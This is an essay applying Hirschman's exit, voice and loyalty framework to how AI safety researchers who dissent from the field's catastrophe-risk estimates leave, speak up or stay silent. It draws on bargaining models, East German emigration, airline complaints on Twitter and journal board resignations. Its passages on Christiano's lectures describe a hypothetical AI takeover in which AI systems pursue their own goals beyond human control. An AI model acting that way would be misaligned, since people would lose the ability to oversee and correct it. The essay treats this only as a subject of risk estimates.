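# Exit, Voice and Loyalty in Disagreement over AI Risk Estimates

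## Hirschman's framework and disagreement about AI risk

In his short 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert O. Hirschman asked what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change things by telling members or leaders what is wrong, which he called voice. Loyalty, his third term, is an attachment that makes members reluctant to leave even when a better option exists elsewhere, so it affects whether they choose exit or voice. Many people instead stay and keep their objections to themselves, which can be called silence. Social scientists have since applied the scheme to migration, trade unions, schools, political parties and marriage.

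With some adjustment, Hirschman's framework also fits disagreement over risk estimates. AI safety researchers try to reduce the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Many of them state that chance as a percentage, known in the field's slang as p(doom). Some privately think their colleagues' usual estimates are far too high or far too low. How these dissenters respond matters to outsiders deciding how seriously to take the estimates. If people with low estimates quit and people with high ones stay, the average among those remaining rises even though nobody has changed their mind. If the people with low estimates stay but say nothing, outsiders who hear only public statements get much the same impression. No substantial published study has applied Hirschman's theory to AI safety, so it can suggest what to look for, but the evidence for it comes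 from elsewhere.

### The Nigerian railways

Hirschman found his leading example in Nigeria, which he had visited for a study of World Bank projects. According to Adelman, in *Listen Closely*, his field notes from 1966 were full of complaints from farmers about freight rates and from merchants about tax collectors, yet his analysis stayed hopeful. The Biafran war broke out soon after, and Hirschman was dismayed that he had missed what was in his own notes.

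Hirschman's narrower puzzle was why the railways kept running badly while lorries took their traffic. They were losing even groundnuts, a bulky crop that had to travel some 800 miles from the north to the ports and should have suited rail. Economists would normally expect such competition to push managers to improve. Hirschman thought it had failed because the railways could count on the public treasury to cover their deficits, so they did not need the lost customers' money. Complaints might have worked instead, but the shippers who minded the delays most, and would have complained loudest, were the first to switch to lorries. He concluded that a railway with no competitors might have improved sooner, because its angriest customers would have had to stay and press for better service.

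The claim that the members who care most about quality often leave first depends on a difference between price and quality. When a price rises, the first customers to leave are those who were barely willing to pay the old one. When quality falls, the people who mind most may be those who valued the product most to begin with. Hirschman's standard case is a declining state school. Suppose, with invented figures, that a private school costs £4,000 a year. One family would pay £500 a year to undo the decline at the state school, and another would pay £6,000. The second family leaves, and the state school loses the parent who would have organised the campaign for better teaching.

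This pattern occurs only when the people who care have a better alternative within reach. If the only alternative is cheaper and worse, they stay and complain. Loyalty can also keep them from leaving long enough for voice to have some effect, though Adelman calls loyalty the weakest of the three concepts and thinks Hirschman treated it more as a default than a choice.

### Who the researchers are

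People in AI safety work for AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for non-profits such as the Alignment Research Center, for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and in universities. The companies pay their own safety staff. Elsewhere, much of the funding is philanthropic, and the largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

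Many of the field's early members came from effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, an internet forum about better reasoning whose members worried about AI long before most people did. Researchers argue on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, on blogs and podcasts, and over lunch. Hirschman later adopted the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell's distinction between vertical voice, which people address to those in charge, and horizontal voice, which is members grumbling to one another. Horizontal voice, including conversation over lunch, probably shapes a field's sense of a normal risk estimate more than vertical voice does.

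### How far apart the estimates are

On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano once led work at OpenAI on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and helped invent the method that trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. If development went on as fast as possible, he put the risk at "something like a coin flip". By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be as unable to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process.

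A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he described the danger over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and as significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed without precautions that slowed them down. His estimates are compatible because they cover different periods and assume different conditions. They also concern takeover, which on his definition some or most of humanity might survive. He could be accurately quoted at either 10% or 50%, so a p(doom) tells readers little without its period, conditions and definition of doom. Retelling distorts the estimates further. Wells wrote under his headline that AI "will probably kill most of us", whereas Christiano had said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which could be true even if its probability were well under a half.

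Hinton gave no percentage that week. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he conceded that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to ensure it stays under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, and Nate Soares are gloomier than either man, and stated their view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

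On 10 November, the day after Christiano's first lecture, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published a very different position. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announced their new non-profit, STABL, and set out their outlook in four theses, with no probability attached. They agree that advanced AI is transformative, but expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit its effects more than progress in the technology will. They think existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. They regard alignment as only one defence among many, and society's resilience as the most neglected. They describe the opposing view, that superintelligence will overcome human bottlenecks, as technological determinism, and attribute it to many heads of AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published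 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI belongs with electricity and the internet and should not be treated as something like a separate species.

The disagreement is therefore about what sets the pace of a takeover as well as about the estimates themselves. Christiano gives a short timescale because he thinks AI systems much better than humans at almost everything may exist within a year, and that people would then have very little chance of controlling them. Someone who thinks institutions set the pace will find a three-year takeover hard to imagine, however good the models become.

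Who counts as a dissenter also depends on the group. A researcher who privately puts AI risk at 20% this century may seem alarmist in a university department and complacent in a group that agrees with Yudkowsky.

### When the product is a belief

The shippers Hirschman described bought transport, whereas members of the AI safety field share, among other things, a rough belief about how likely catastrophe is. Treating that belief as the product whose quality has declined changes the theory in several ways.

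A researcher who leaves the AI risk field because he finds the usual estimates silly takes no revenue with him. His employer pays his salary to somebody else, and the donors, who are not the ones leaving, may never hear of it. When a railway loses a shipper, it loses a fare, and its accountants can see the loss even if its managers do not care. In this respect the field is closer to the Nigerian railways, whose losses the treasury covered, than to an ordinary firm.

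Members also disagree about whether the product has got worse at all. When the usual estimate in a community goes from 10% to 30%, some members think their colleagues have become more sensible and others think they have become less so. Hirschman's chapter on political parties fits this better than his railway example. A party that moves left pleases one wing and annoys the other, whereas the railway's shippers all wanted the groundnuts to arrive on time. Hirschman thought that the voters furthest from the centre had power because, with no other party to go to, they put special energy into voice. Economists had assumed that having nowhere else to go made these voters powerless. As examples of their influence, Hirschman pointed to the Republicans' choice of Barry Goldwater in 1964 and the Democrats' choice of George McGovern in 1972.

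People also cannot usefully check the quality of a risk estimate by waiting. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a follow-up essay with the same title as his book, Hirschman (1974) discussed cases like this, using day care for small children as his example. Parents could not easily judge its quality, there were no clear standards, and providers did not really know how to do it well either. He expected this wherever "motivation to solve a problem is outrunning understanding", and he argued that voice is most valuable there because a complaint gives details that a silent departure mostly leaves out. Estimating AI risk seems to fit this description well. A colleague who explains why she puts the risk at 2% gives others reasoning they can examine. If she simply leaves, they cannot tell whether she disagreed, burned out or moved to be closer to family.

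The largest change concerns what leaving achieves. A shipper who switched to lorries no longer depended on the railway. Late in the 1970 book, Hirschman turned to cases where such a complete break is impossible, which he called the difficult exit from public goods. Parents who take their child out of a bad state school still live among people the school has educated, so they go on consuming its product after they stop being members. Hirschman argued that someone in this position should consider how her departure will affect the organisation, since she will have to live with the result. Her choice is whether to use voice from inside the organisation or from outside it.

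AI risk is an extreme case because researchers who leave the field are still exposed to its errors. A researcher who quits because he thinks his colleagues are far too relaxed about the danger is as exposed as before to whatever AI companies build. If he quits because he thinks they exaggerate it, the effects on him are milder but still real, since their warnings help to pass laws and divert talent and money from other problems.

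One might therefore expect a great deal of voice, and Hirschman came to expect it more generally. In the 1974 essay he admitted that he had too readily treated voice as a burden. He had watched students protest after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings, and concluded that people sometimes value speaking up for its own sake when the public interest is at stake. He wrote that customers leave a firm when its food tastes worse but complain when the food is a health hazard.

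The two kinds of dissenter may not get that reward equally, though. Warning people about a hazard feels like public service, but telling worried colleagues that the hazard is probably small can feel like pedantry or an insult to their life's work. It would feel different to someone who thinks exaggerated fear is itself harmful.

### Leaving what, and in which direction

An account of exit has to specify what a person has left, which could be an employer, the field or the community. Christiano has left employers but stayed in the field. He left OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, now runs the Alignment Research Center, and has recently joined OpenAI's board. Another researcher might leave the field for a job building ordinary software and still post on LessWrong every week. A third might keep his job on a company's safety team but drop out of effective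 altruism, stop reading the forums and make other friends. A survey of one company's staff would miss the first, a survey of safety researchers would miss the second, and a forum poll would miss the third, though his estimate may be no different from those of the forum's users.

Moves between employers are also the least informative kind of exit. Hirschman noted in his 1974 essay that dissatisfied customers can circulate among equally unsatisfactory suppliers. Each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, so none learns that its customers are dissatisfied. The same could happen to AI companies when safety researchers leave one for another.

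It also matters whether the people who leave have low or high estimates of the risk, though the pattern can only be inferred. People who think the risk is small can move to ordinary AI development, which uses similar skills and requires no particular view about catastrophe. People who think it is enormous have no other field to move to and, like Goldwater's supporters, have good reason to speak up. The field as a whole should therefore lose more people with low estimates than with high ones. AI companies may instead lose more people with very high estimates, since those employees may come to feel that they are helping to build what they fear, and can move to a non-profit or a campaign. Their resignations could make a company's safety staff look calmer and the independent groups look more alarmed, even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

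Hirschman's theory is about members, so it explains little about people who never joined the field. A student who finds the usual estimates absurd and goes into medicine has not exited, but her estimate is still missing from the field's average.

### Leaving and speaking at once

In the railway story, the more people leave, the fewer are left to complain. Critics objected early on, with good reason, that people can do both. An official can resign and then give interviews, and a customer who might leave gets a better hearing than one who cannot. Hirschman himself, in *Exit and voice* (2008), a dictionary entry on his theory, called the two "not mutually exclusive responses".

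East Germany led Hirschman to revise the theory in earnest. For most of that state's forty years, exit had weakened voice, much as the 1970 book would suggest, because people who might have led an opposition went west instead. In 1989 the two stopped working against each other. As tens of thousands left, many through Hungary, crowds of people who meant to stay protested in Leipzig and other cities to demand change. Hirschman (1993) examined the events in detail and concluded that private emigration and public protest had together brought the government down. The sudden, highly visible departures showed loyal citizens how bad things had become.

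Christiano combines exit and voice less dramatically. He left OpenAI's staff, returned as a board member, and now says publicly that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He did not say where anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic stands on a pause. He is about as well placed to speak as anyone in the field, and his dissent is on the side of more alarm. The shipper with the groundnuts is much more like a junior researcher who thinks the risk is 1% and drifts into an ordinary software job without telling anyone why.

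## Modelling the choice to speak, leave or stay silent

A researcher who thinks her colleagues have badly misjudged the risk of catastrophe can tell them so, leave, or stay and say nothing. In a simple model, she assigns a value to each option and picks the highest. Speaking is worth qb − v, where q is the chance that speaking changes the field's view, b is what that change would be worth to her, and v is the money, standing, friendships and time she expects to lose by disagreeing openly. Leaving is worth e − L, where e is her gain from the best job or community open to her elsewhere and L is her loyalty, measured as the value she places on keeping the attachment. Silence is worth 0, the baseline for the other two.

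In this invented example, a researcher values changing her field's view at 100 and thinks she has a 5% chance of doing so. Speaking up therefore has an expected benefit of 5, but its drawbacks amount to 8, for a net value of −3. She values an outside job at 20, and her loyalty takes 10 off that, so leaving has a net value of 10 and she leaves. The table shows her choice under other circumstances.

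| Loyalty (L) | Cost of voice (v) | Chance of success (q) | Speaking pays | Leaving pays | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.05 | −3 | 10 | Leaves |
| 25 | 8 | 0.05 | −3 | −5 | Stays silent |
| 25 | 2 | 0.05 | 3 | −5 | Speaks |
| 10 | 2 | 0.05 | 3 | 10 | Leaves |
| 10 | 2 | 0.15 | 13 | 10 | Speaks |

Her opinion of the risk is the same in every row. In the second, she is too attached to leave and too exposed to object, so an observer could not tell her from a colleague who agrees with everybody. In the fourth, the penalty for speaking has become small, but she has a good job to go to, so she takes it. The last row adds a credible threat to leave. Her colleagues want to keep her and know she will go if they dismiss her view, so they are more likely to be persuaded. The threat would not have been enough if the penalty for speaking were still 8, because speaking would then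 have been worth only 7 to her.

The rule's weakness is that it makes her choose only one option. Leaving the field does not put her out of reach of AI risk, so she would get most of the benefit of correcting the field's view wherever she worked. In the fourth row she could therefore both speak and leave, for a total of 13. Strictly, she should speak whenever qb exceeds v and leave whenever e exceeds L, and she can make each decision separately. They become alternatives only if speaking makes her outside option worse or leaving loses her an audience. Both seem plausible, since a future employer in the same field may read her criticism, and people may stop reading her once she works on something unrelated.

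The rule also treats q as a fact about the world, like the chance of rain, even though it depends on how other people respond to her. Game theory studies choices like this, where each person's best move depends on what the others do.

### Bargaining with leaders who can give way

Hirschman's formal treatment, in the appendices to the 1970 book, consisted mostly of graphs of consumer demand. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, turned the theory into a game in which an organisation's leaders and members disagree about a policy. If the policy gives the members x, a number between 0 and 1, the leaders get 1 − x. If the members leave, they get m and the leaders get n. These add up to less than 1, so there is always some policy that both sides would prefer to a departure.

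The members move first and choose whether to organise, which is what voice mainly means in this model. Organising reduces their payoff by w. If they organise, they bargain with the leaders, and each side gets what it would have got from a departure plus half the remaining surplus. If they do not, the leaders make a single offer, just good enough to stop them leaving, so the members get only m. The members therefore organise when w is less than half the surplus, (1 − m − n)/2.

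Suppose, for illustration, that m and n are both 0.2 and organising costs 0.25. Unorganised members get 0.2. Organised members get 0.5, or 0.25 after the cost, so members organise. If better jobs then appear elsewhere and m rises to 0.4, organised members would get 0.6 before the cost and unorganised members 0.4. The gain of 0.2 no longer covers the cost, so members stay quiet, but they are better off than before, with 0.4 instead of 0.25.

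Hirschman argued both that easy exit weakens voice and that the possibility of exit strengthens it, and readers wondered how both could be true. In Gehlbach's game, each claim holds at a different stage. A better exit option gives members less reason to make the effort to negotiate, but it gets them a better deal once they are negotiating.

The leaders' own losses matter too. If m returns to 0.2 and n rises to 0.4, a departure hardly hurts the leaders, and organised members would get only 0.4. The gain is again 0.2, so they stay quiet. Gehlbach gives the example of Russian workers in the 1990s who put up with months of unpaid wages. The arrears were concentrated among employers who dominated their local labour markets and had little to fear from resignations, so workers could expect little from a strike. A safety researcher whom a company could replace within a week would be in a similar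 position.

The game also distinguishes two things that Hirschman called loyalty. The first is an "exit tax", which makes leaving more painful. Suppose loyalty cuts m from 0.4 to 0.2 for the members who were getting 0.4 without organising. They now organise, as Hirschman expected, but end up with only 0.25 because the leaders know they are reluctant to leave. The second is a "voice subsidy", a sense of duty to put things right that makes organising less of a burden. If it cuts w from 0.25 to 0.15 while m stays at 0.4, the members organise and keep 0.45. The L in the decision rule is an exit tax. A researcher who feels she owes her colleagues her honest opinion has the second kind of loyalty, which would lower v.

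Leaders in Gehlbach's game always gain by making voice harder. Blocking exit can help or hurt them, because it lets them offer members less but makes members more likely to organise. East Germany's rulers fitted this pattern when they suppressed dissent at home and encouraged some of their loudest critics to emigrate. Unlike those critics, members in the game never leave. They are identical and the leaders know exactly what they will accept, so the leaders always offer enough to keep them. Gehlbach admits that the game leaves out a good deal, including the difficulty of getting people to organise. Its members do so whenever they would benefit.

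### Why a complaint may need a threat behind it

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, model one citizen facing a government that has taken something worth 1 from her. She can exit for a payoff of E, accept the loss and stay for a payoff of 0, or complain, which reduces her payoff by c. They call accepting the loss "loyalty", although it is really silence, and they do not assume that she feels any attachment. If she complains, the government either returns what it took or ignores her, in which case she chooses again between exiting and staying.

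The game is solved backwards, from the last move. If E is zero or less, she will stay whatever happens, so the government can ignore her and, knowing this, she does not complain. If E is positive, she will leave when ignored. The government then returns what it took, which is worth 1, only if keeping her is worth more than that, in which case it depends on her. Even then, she complains only if winning would leave her at least as well off as leaving, that is, if 1 − c is no less than E. If c is 0.2 and E is 0.9, she leaves a government that would have backed down. Hirschman's better-off parents may have done the same when they chose a private school, though they could have forced the state school to improve.

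In Clark and colleagues' game, a complaint works only when the person making it could leave and the people hearing it would mind if they did. Clark and colleagues think Hirschman had the order of causes backwards. He wrote that people often decide whether to leave by considering what voice might achieve, but in the game, what voice can achieve depends on whether the person could leave. He also thought voice mattered most where exit was difficult, whereas they find it useless there. Critics have since argued that people who cannot leave may be the ones who band together.

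In the game, silence is an unreliable measure of opinion. A citizen who says nothing may be content, or she may expect to be ignored. Exit is also ambiguous, because the government she left might have ignored her complaint or given in to it. Clark and colleagues then add an earlier step in which the government decides whether to take anything from her. It takes nothing from people it depends on who could go elsewhere, so they have no need to complain, and counting complaints would miss their influence. On a safety team, a senior researcher might never object because managers already make plans she will accept.

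When everyone in this game has full information, citizens complain only if it will work. In real life people also complain in vain, which the model can explain by adding uncertainty. A citizen who overestimates how much the government needs her complains, learns her mistake and leaves. A citizen with no alternative can sometimes win a concession because the government cannot tell her apart from someone who has one, so it helps her to hide her lack of options. Clark and colleagues suspect that much everyday complaining comes from people who have misjudged their leverage in one of these ways.

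### Leaving together

Both games treat the members as one person, or as people who have already agreed to act as one. Academic journals are a test case for what happens without such an agreement. A publisher usually owns a journal's title, but the journal's reputation depends on editors and board members who can resign and whom the publisher typically does not employ. Cumming (2026), in *Owning What Can Quit*, models a publisher that wants to replace an editor, perhaps to print more papers. The board can protest and, if the publisher goes ahead, resign and found a rival journal, taking part of the reputation with it. With full information, the publisher backs down when the threat is credible and the publisher would gain less from the change than it would lose in reputation.

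The harder problem is getting the board to leave together, because a new journal is worth nothing unless enough members join it. Suppose a place on a successful rival is worth a to each member, the publisher's new policy does each member harm h, and the rival needs a share k of the board to succeed. The burden of moving differs between members, and S(x) is the share for whom it is below x. If S(h) < k ≤ S(a + h), the same board can behave in two quite different ways.

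The figures here are again invented. A member who leaves avoids a harm of 10 and, if the rival succeeds, also gains a place on it worth 30. The rival needs half the board to succeed. The burden of moving is less than 10 for 15% of members and less than 40 for 70% of them. If everyone expects the rival to succeed, the 70% leave and it succeeds. If everyone expects it to fail, only the 15% leave, one or two at a time, and no rival appears. The members' opinions of the publisher are the same in both cases. An outside body can resolve this by promising in advance to support the rival however many people join. Leaving then makes sense for each of the 70% whatever the others do.

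In the summer of 2026, Elsevier decided not to keep the chief editor of *Games and Economic Behavior*, a leading game theory journal, and the other editors resigned along with 58 of the 62 advisory editors. The Game Theory Society later cut its ties with the journal and began exploring a successor. After Elsevier replaced the founding editor of *Finance Research Letters* in 2014, board members left individually and did not found a successor. Cumming uses these journals to illustrate the two outcomes. He was one of the editors Elsevier brought in at *Finance Research Letters*, and has since had a separate dispute with the company.

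Cumming also coded all 57 mass resignations that the website Retraction Watch listed between 2015 and 2026. In 19 of them, the owner had removed or replaced an editor, and it never reversed that decision after the board resigned. Owners changed course after resignations in only three of the 57 cases, each time over an individual paper. This is decent evidence that resigning comes too late to change the owner's mind. The list can't show how often threats succeed, because it leaves out cases where the owner gave in before anyone resigned. He found one documented case of this, at the *European Law Journal* in 2018, where the publisher withdrew an appointment after a collective protest.

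In his model, boards that would otherwise complain and stay can make a believable threat by publicly pledging to resign, because breaking the pledge would be embarrassing. His example from outside publishing is OpenAI. When its board removed the chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft said it could hire the whole staff, and about 600 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go there. Within days the chief executive was back and the company had a new board. Each employee had an offer and could see how many others had signed, so none had to wonder whether they would be leaving alone.

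### Persuading people who cannot concede

In all three games, somebody on the other side can make concessions. Managers at an AI company can delay a product, pay for another safety team or reinstate a chief executive. The AI safety field has funders and prominent figures, but nobody in charge of what its members believe. If a hundred researchers threatened to quit over Christiano's 10% estimate, he could invite his critics to lecture, hire some of them or talk about the estimate less often, and any of these might be a reasonable concession. But he could not honestly lower his estimate to 6% unless they gave him a reason to think it was wrong.

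An older model, Banerjee and Somanathan's *A Simple Model of Voice* (2001), comes closer to this situation. It describes a group whose members all want the same thing but start with different beliefs about which of two states the world is in. A leader chooses a policy according to her own belief. One member may find a piece of evidence and can decide whether to pass it on. The leader cannot promise anything in return, so voice supplies information without any bargaining. If she hears the evidence, she revises her belief by the ordinary rules of probability and sets policy accordingly.

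If members can hide evidence but cannot fake it, they hide whatever would push the leader further from their own view. Suppose a leader puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% and a dissenter puts it at 5%. The dissenter finds evidence that is half as likely to turn up if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. It lowers his estimate to about 3% and would lower the leader's to about 18%, so he shares it. He then finds evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if catastrophe is coming. It raises his estimate to nearly 10%, but he keeps it to himself because it would raise the leader's to about 46%, and he already thinks hers is too high. Without lying, he has told the leader only the reassuring half of what he knows. A colleague who puts the risk at 80% would share the alarming evidence and hide the reassuring evidence.

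In fairly like-minded groups, the members furthest from the leader have the most reason to bring her evidence, and that evidence tends to pull her towards the middle. The outcome is much worse in a large, divided group where people can invent evidence and the leader cannot tell who is speaking. So many people would mislead a moderate leader that she ignores everyone. Moderates say nothing, and only a leader with extreme views still hears anything useful, because few people would want to deceive her. What she hears makes her more extreme.

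Seen this way, only some of the bargaining results hold for risk estimates. The claim that voice is useless without a credible exit fails. A junior researcher with no other job offer who finds a real mistake in a well-known argument for doom can change minds with it, because the mistake is there whether or not she can leave. Likewise, a threat to resign is not evidence about AI. In the last row of the table, it raised her chance of success from 5% to 15%, which makes sense if she wants her manager to fund a project. If she wants him to lower his estimate, the threat might get him to read her memo, but he would still have to find the memo convincing. He may also take her willingness to resign as a sign that she has thought hard about the question.

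Gehlbach's conclusion that leaders always want to suppress voice is also weaker here, because it depends on a conflict of interest. Leaders who sincerely want an accurate estimate gain from hearing objections. A company that sells products, or a campaign group that raises money by alarming donors, might not gain from hearing them.

Silence is still ambiguous here, because that requires only that speaking has a downside and is unlikely to work. The distinction between loyalty that keeps people from leaving and loyalty that gets them to speak also still applies. The condition for leaving together holds up well too, since founding an institute takes people and money but does not require anyone else to change their mind. Researchers who think the usual estimates are much too high might each be willing to join a separate institute but unwilling to go first. A funder who promised to pay for the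 institute regardless of how many joined would be doing what a learned society does for a departing board.

In Banerjee and Somanathan's model, making it easier to speak always helps when listeners can check what they hear. When they cannot, making it harder can get more information through, because fewer people will go to the trouble just to mislead. In the table, cutting v from 8 to 2 led a silent member to speak. If her colleagues took criticism less seriously because it was easier to voice, and q fell from 0.05 to 0.01, the net value of speaking would be −1 and she would go silent again.

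How much this matters depends on what her objection is based on. If she has run an experiment on an AI model, other researchers with access to the model can repeat it, and they don't need to consider what she sacrificed by publishing. But if her low estimate comes from a feeling that governments and companies will react in time, her colleagues can't check it by repeating an experiment, so they are more likely to judge the claim by who is making it.

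## Tests of whether exit weakens voice

Game theorists can build models in which easy exit discourages complaint and others in which it makes complaint effective. The evidence on which happens more often comes from settings far from any research field. Economists and political scientists have studied East German demonstrators, American airline passengers and nineteenth-century Swedish workers, and they have not all reached the same conclusion.

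### Leaving and marching in East Germany

For most of East Germany's history, its people had an unusually good way out and protested little in public. Gehlbach points out that East Germans who reached the West automatically became citizens and kept their language and culture. Even after the Berlin Wall went up, at least 10,000 people a year moved west. After an uprising was violently suppressed in 1953, the country stayed calm while discontent kept breaking out in neighbouring communist states.

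This supports Hirschman's original theory less than it seems to, because protest was also more dangerous in East Germany. The Soviet Union tolerated less dissent on the front line of the Cold War, and East German dissidents had no institution like Poland's Catholic Church to support them. Either difference could explain the calm even if emigration had no effect.

In the autumn of 1989 emigration and protest grew together. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann counts demonstrations on thirteen consecutive Mondays, from 25 September to 18 December. More than 300,000 people came on 6 November, a few days before the Wall fell. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist at the University of Leipzig who had watched the events closely, argued that they contradicted Hirschman's model, which mostly treated exit and voice as rivals. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*,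 called Pollack's articles the most stimulating he had read on the subject and revised the theory. He also interviewed participants in Leipzig and Dresden. Some told him that the crowd's chant of "we're staying here" had meant "you won't get rid of us", which was a threat to a government that had long pushed its critics over the border.

Gehlbach offers several explanations for the change. Protest had become safer, since Soviet leaders had let Poland and Hungary reform without intervening. If that was the main cause, emigration may have contributed little. East Germany's leaders had also become more concerned about the departures, which strengthened the bargaining position of those who stayed. The most interesting possibility is that emigration informed the people who stayed. A government that could not stop its citizens from leaving was probably weaker than it had looked. The departures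 also showed people how unhappy their neighbours were, which they had been discouraged from discussing, so they could expect others to join them in protest.

Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim tested the relationship statistically in 2003, comparing emigration and protest across East German counties or municipalities. According to Gehlbach, they found an inverted U, with protest rising with emigration up to a point and then falling as emigration increased further. General misery could explain the rise by itself, because a miserable town would produce more emigrants and more demonstrators. It explains the fall less easily, which fits the idea that a town eventually loses the people who would have organised the marches. Gehlbach does not report how steep the curve was or where it turned, so his account can't be used to predict how many departures a group can withstand.

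Some East Germans also protested because they wanted to leave. Michel, Miller and Peters examined East Germans' applications to emigrate in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* and found that the authorities were more likely to release active opponents. That gave anyone who wanted an exit permit a reason to join the opposition. Hirschman mentions a similar case from Cuba, where slaves in the 1880s brought legal charges against their owners to win their freedom, a tactic the historian Rebecca Scott called "voice in pursuit of exit". A count of protesters therefore includes some people who don't want to reform what they are protesting about.

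### Complaints about late flights

Complaints are hard to study because companies rarely publish them. For *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) bought every tweet that mentioned one of the seven largest US airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. Removing retweets and unrelated tweets, such as those about Manchester United, left about 3.9 million. They could match 36% of these to the writer's home city. For each airline, city and day, they compared the number of tweets with the number of the airline's flights there that left more than 15 minutes late or were cancelled.

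Raw counts would have been misleading because Delta had about 158 late or cancelled flights a day in Atlanta, its main hub, while US Airways had about two. Gans and colleagues therefore compared each airline with its own normal day in the same city. They expressed the difference in standard deviations, which measure how much a quantity usually varies. They also compared airlines within the same city on the same day, so that a snowstorm over Chicago would not count against any one airline.

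When an airline's delays rose by one standard deviation, tweets about the airline rose by 0.078 of a standard deviation. The effect is small, but it depended heavily on the airline's share of the local market. It was 0.069 where the airline ran less than 30% of the city's flights, about 0.117 where it ran between 30% and 50%, and about 0.156 where it ran more than half. Tweets that mentioned lateness rose about twice as much as other tweets, which suggests that the increase didn't come only from bored passengers tweeting more while they waited at the gate. Gans and colleagues also cite a study by Beard, Macher and Mayo, who found fewer complaints to the US telecoms regulator in more competitive markets.

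These results appear to support Hirschman's original claim, since passengers in Atlanta cannot easily avoid Delta and so complain to it. Gans and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which the airline's motives matter as much as the passenger's. An airline that dominates a city charges higher fares there and loses more when a regular customer leaves. Passengers know this and complain because they expect the airline to care. In a perfectly competitive market, the airline would earn almost nothing from each customer and would not try to placate anyone. A pure monopolist would not try either, because an angry customer would have to come back. On this account, complaint requires some possibility of exit and should decline under both perfect competition and pure monopoly.

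The airlines' replies give this explanation some support. They answered about 21% of tweets, and were more likely to answer people from cities where they ran more than 30% of the flights and people who mentioned a frequent-flier programme. Customers who got an answer to their first tweet were also more likely to tweet at the airline again, though they may simply have been keener Twitter users.

Both explanations predict more complaints where one airline dominates, and Gans and colleagues could not use the tweets to tell them apart because they never observed which passengers stopped flying with which airline. Miller (2016), an economist who discussed the paper at the US Federal Trade Commission, asked whether voice was a substitute for exit and whether it disciplined the airlines at all. Neither question can be answered from the data. Tweeting about a late flight also takes only a minute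 and does not put the passenger's career at risk, so the study offers little evidence about people who fear the consequences of speaking up.

### Swedish workers who could go to America

Workers who confront an employer do take such a risk, and the Swedish evidence suggests that having the option to leave made them bolder. Karadja and Prawitz (2019), in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, studied the places that Swedes left for the United States in the nineteenth century. They used frost and travel costs to isolate the effect of emigration, since discontent might have caused both more emigration and more strikes in the same districts. Severe frosts in the 1860s started a first wave of departures, and more people left from frost-hit areas where the journey to an emigration port was cheap. Later emigrants followed relatives and neighbours. Karadja and Prawitz argue that the combination of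 frost and travel costs affected local politics decades later only through emigration.

Uppsala University's *Emigration also affects those who stay behind* summarises research which found that emigration substantially increased labour movement membership, strike participation and voting. It suggests that contacts in America gave workers a stronger position against employers, so more of them organised despite the risks.

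In Gehlbach's game, a better outside option on its own makes members less likely to organise. The game can still fit the Swedish result if emigration made labour scarce and employers came to fear further departures. A simpler possible explanation, which the game leaves out, is that the option to emigrate made joining a union less risky. A worker who joins may lose his job, but he has less to fear if a cousin in Minnesota can find him another, even if he never threatens to leave.

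The study covers whole districts over decades, so it cannot show whether the people with relatives in America were the ones who went on strike. Pettersson-Lidbom (2022) has also published a comment on it, *Exit Voice and Political Change*, and a general theory should not rest on this one case. The study is still a useful counterweight to the railway case, in which the people with alternatives left and their complaints were lost.

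### Schoppa's quiet middle

The political scientist Leonard Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that recent theorists have overrated exit. He mainly criticizes *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, by Clark and colleagues, in which complaints work only for people who could leave. The paper's example is the Wallenbergs, a family that controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have moved its money abroad, so the Wallenbergs hardly needed to ask for low taxes.

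Schoppa accepts that people like the Wallenbergs have power, but he objects that the formal models assume members have already organised, or will do so whenever they would benefit. He regards getting organised as central to politics. People may organise more readily when they cannot leave. In an example he borrows from Luis Medina, who has written about how collective action starts, a dictator considers raising the price of water fivefold. Nobody can give up water or find a cheaper supplier, so a few people protest, others see that they would have company, and the protest can grow quickly. People who cannot easily move away also tend to know their neighbours, which helps when somebody needs to gather a crowd.

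The trapped citizens can have influence without overthrowing anyone. A dictator doesn't know how much people will bear, so a sensible one doubles the price and backs off at the first signs of trouble. Early protest works here because it gives him information he lacked. Clark and colleagues' main model rules this out by assuming that the government already knows everything relevant about its citizens and that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

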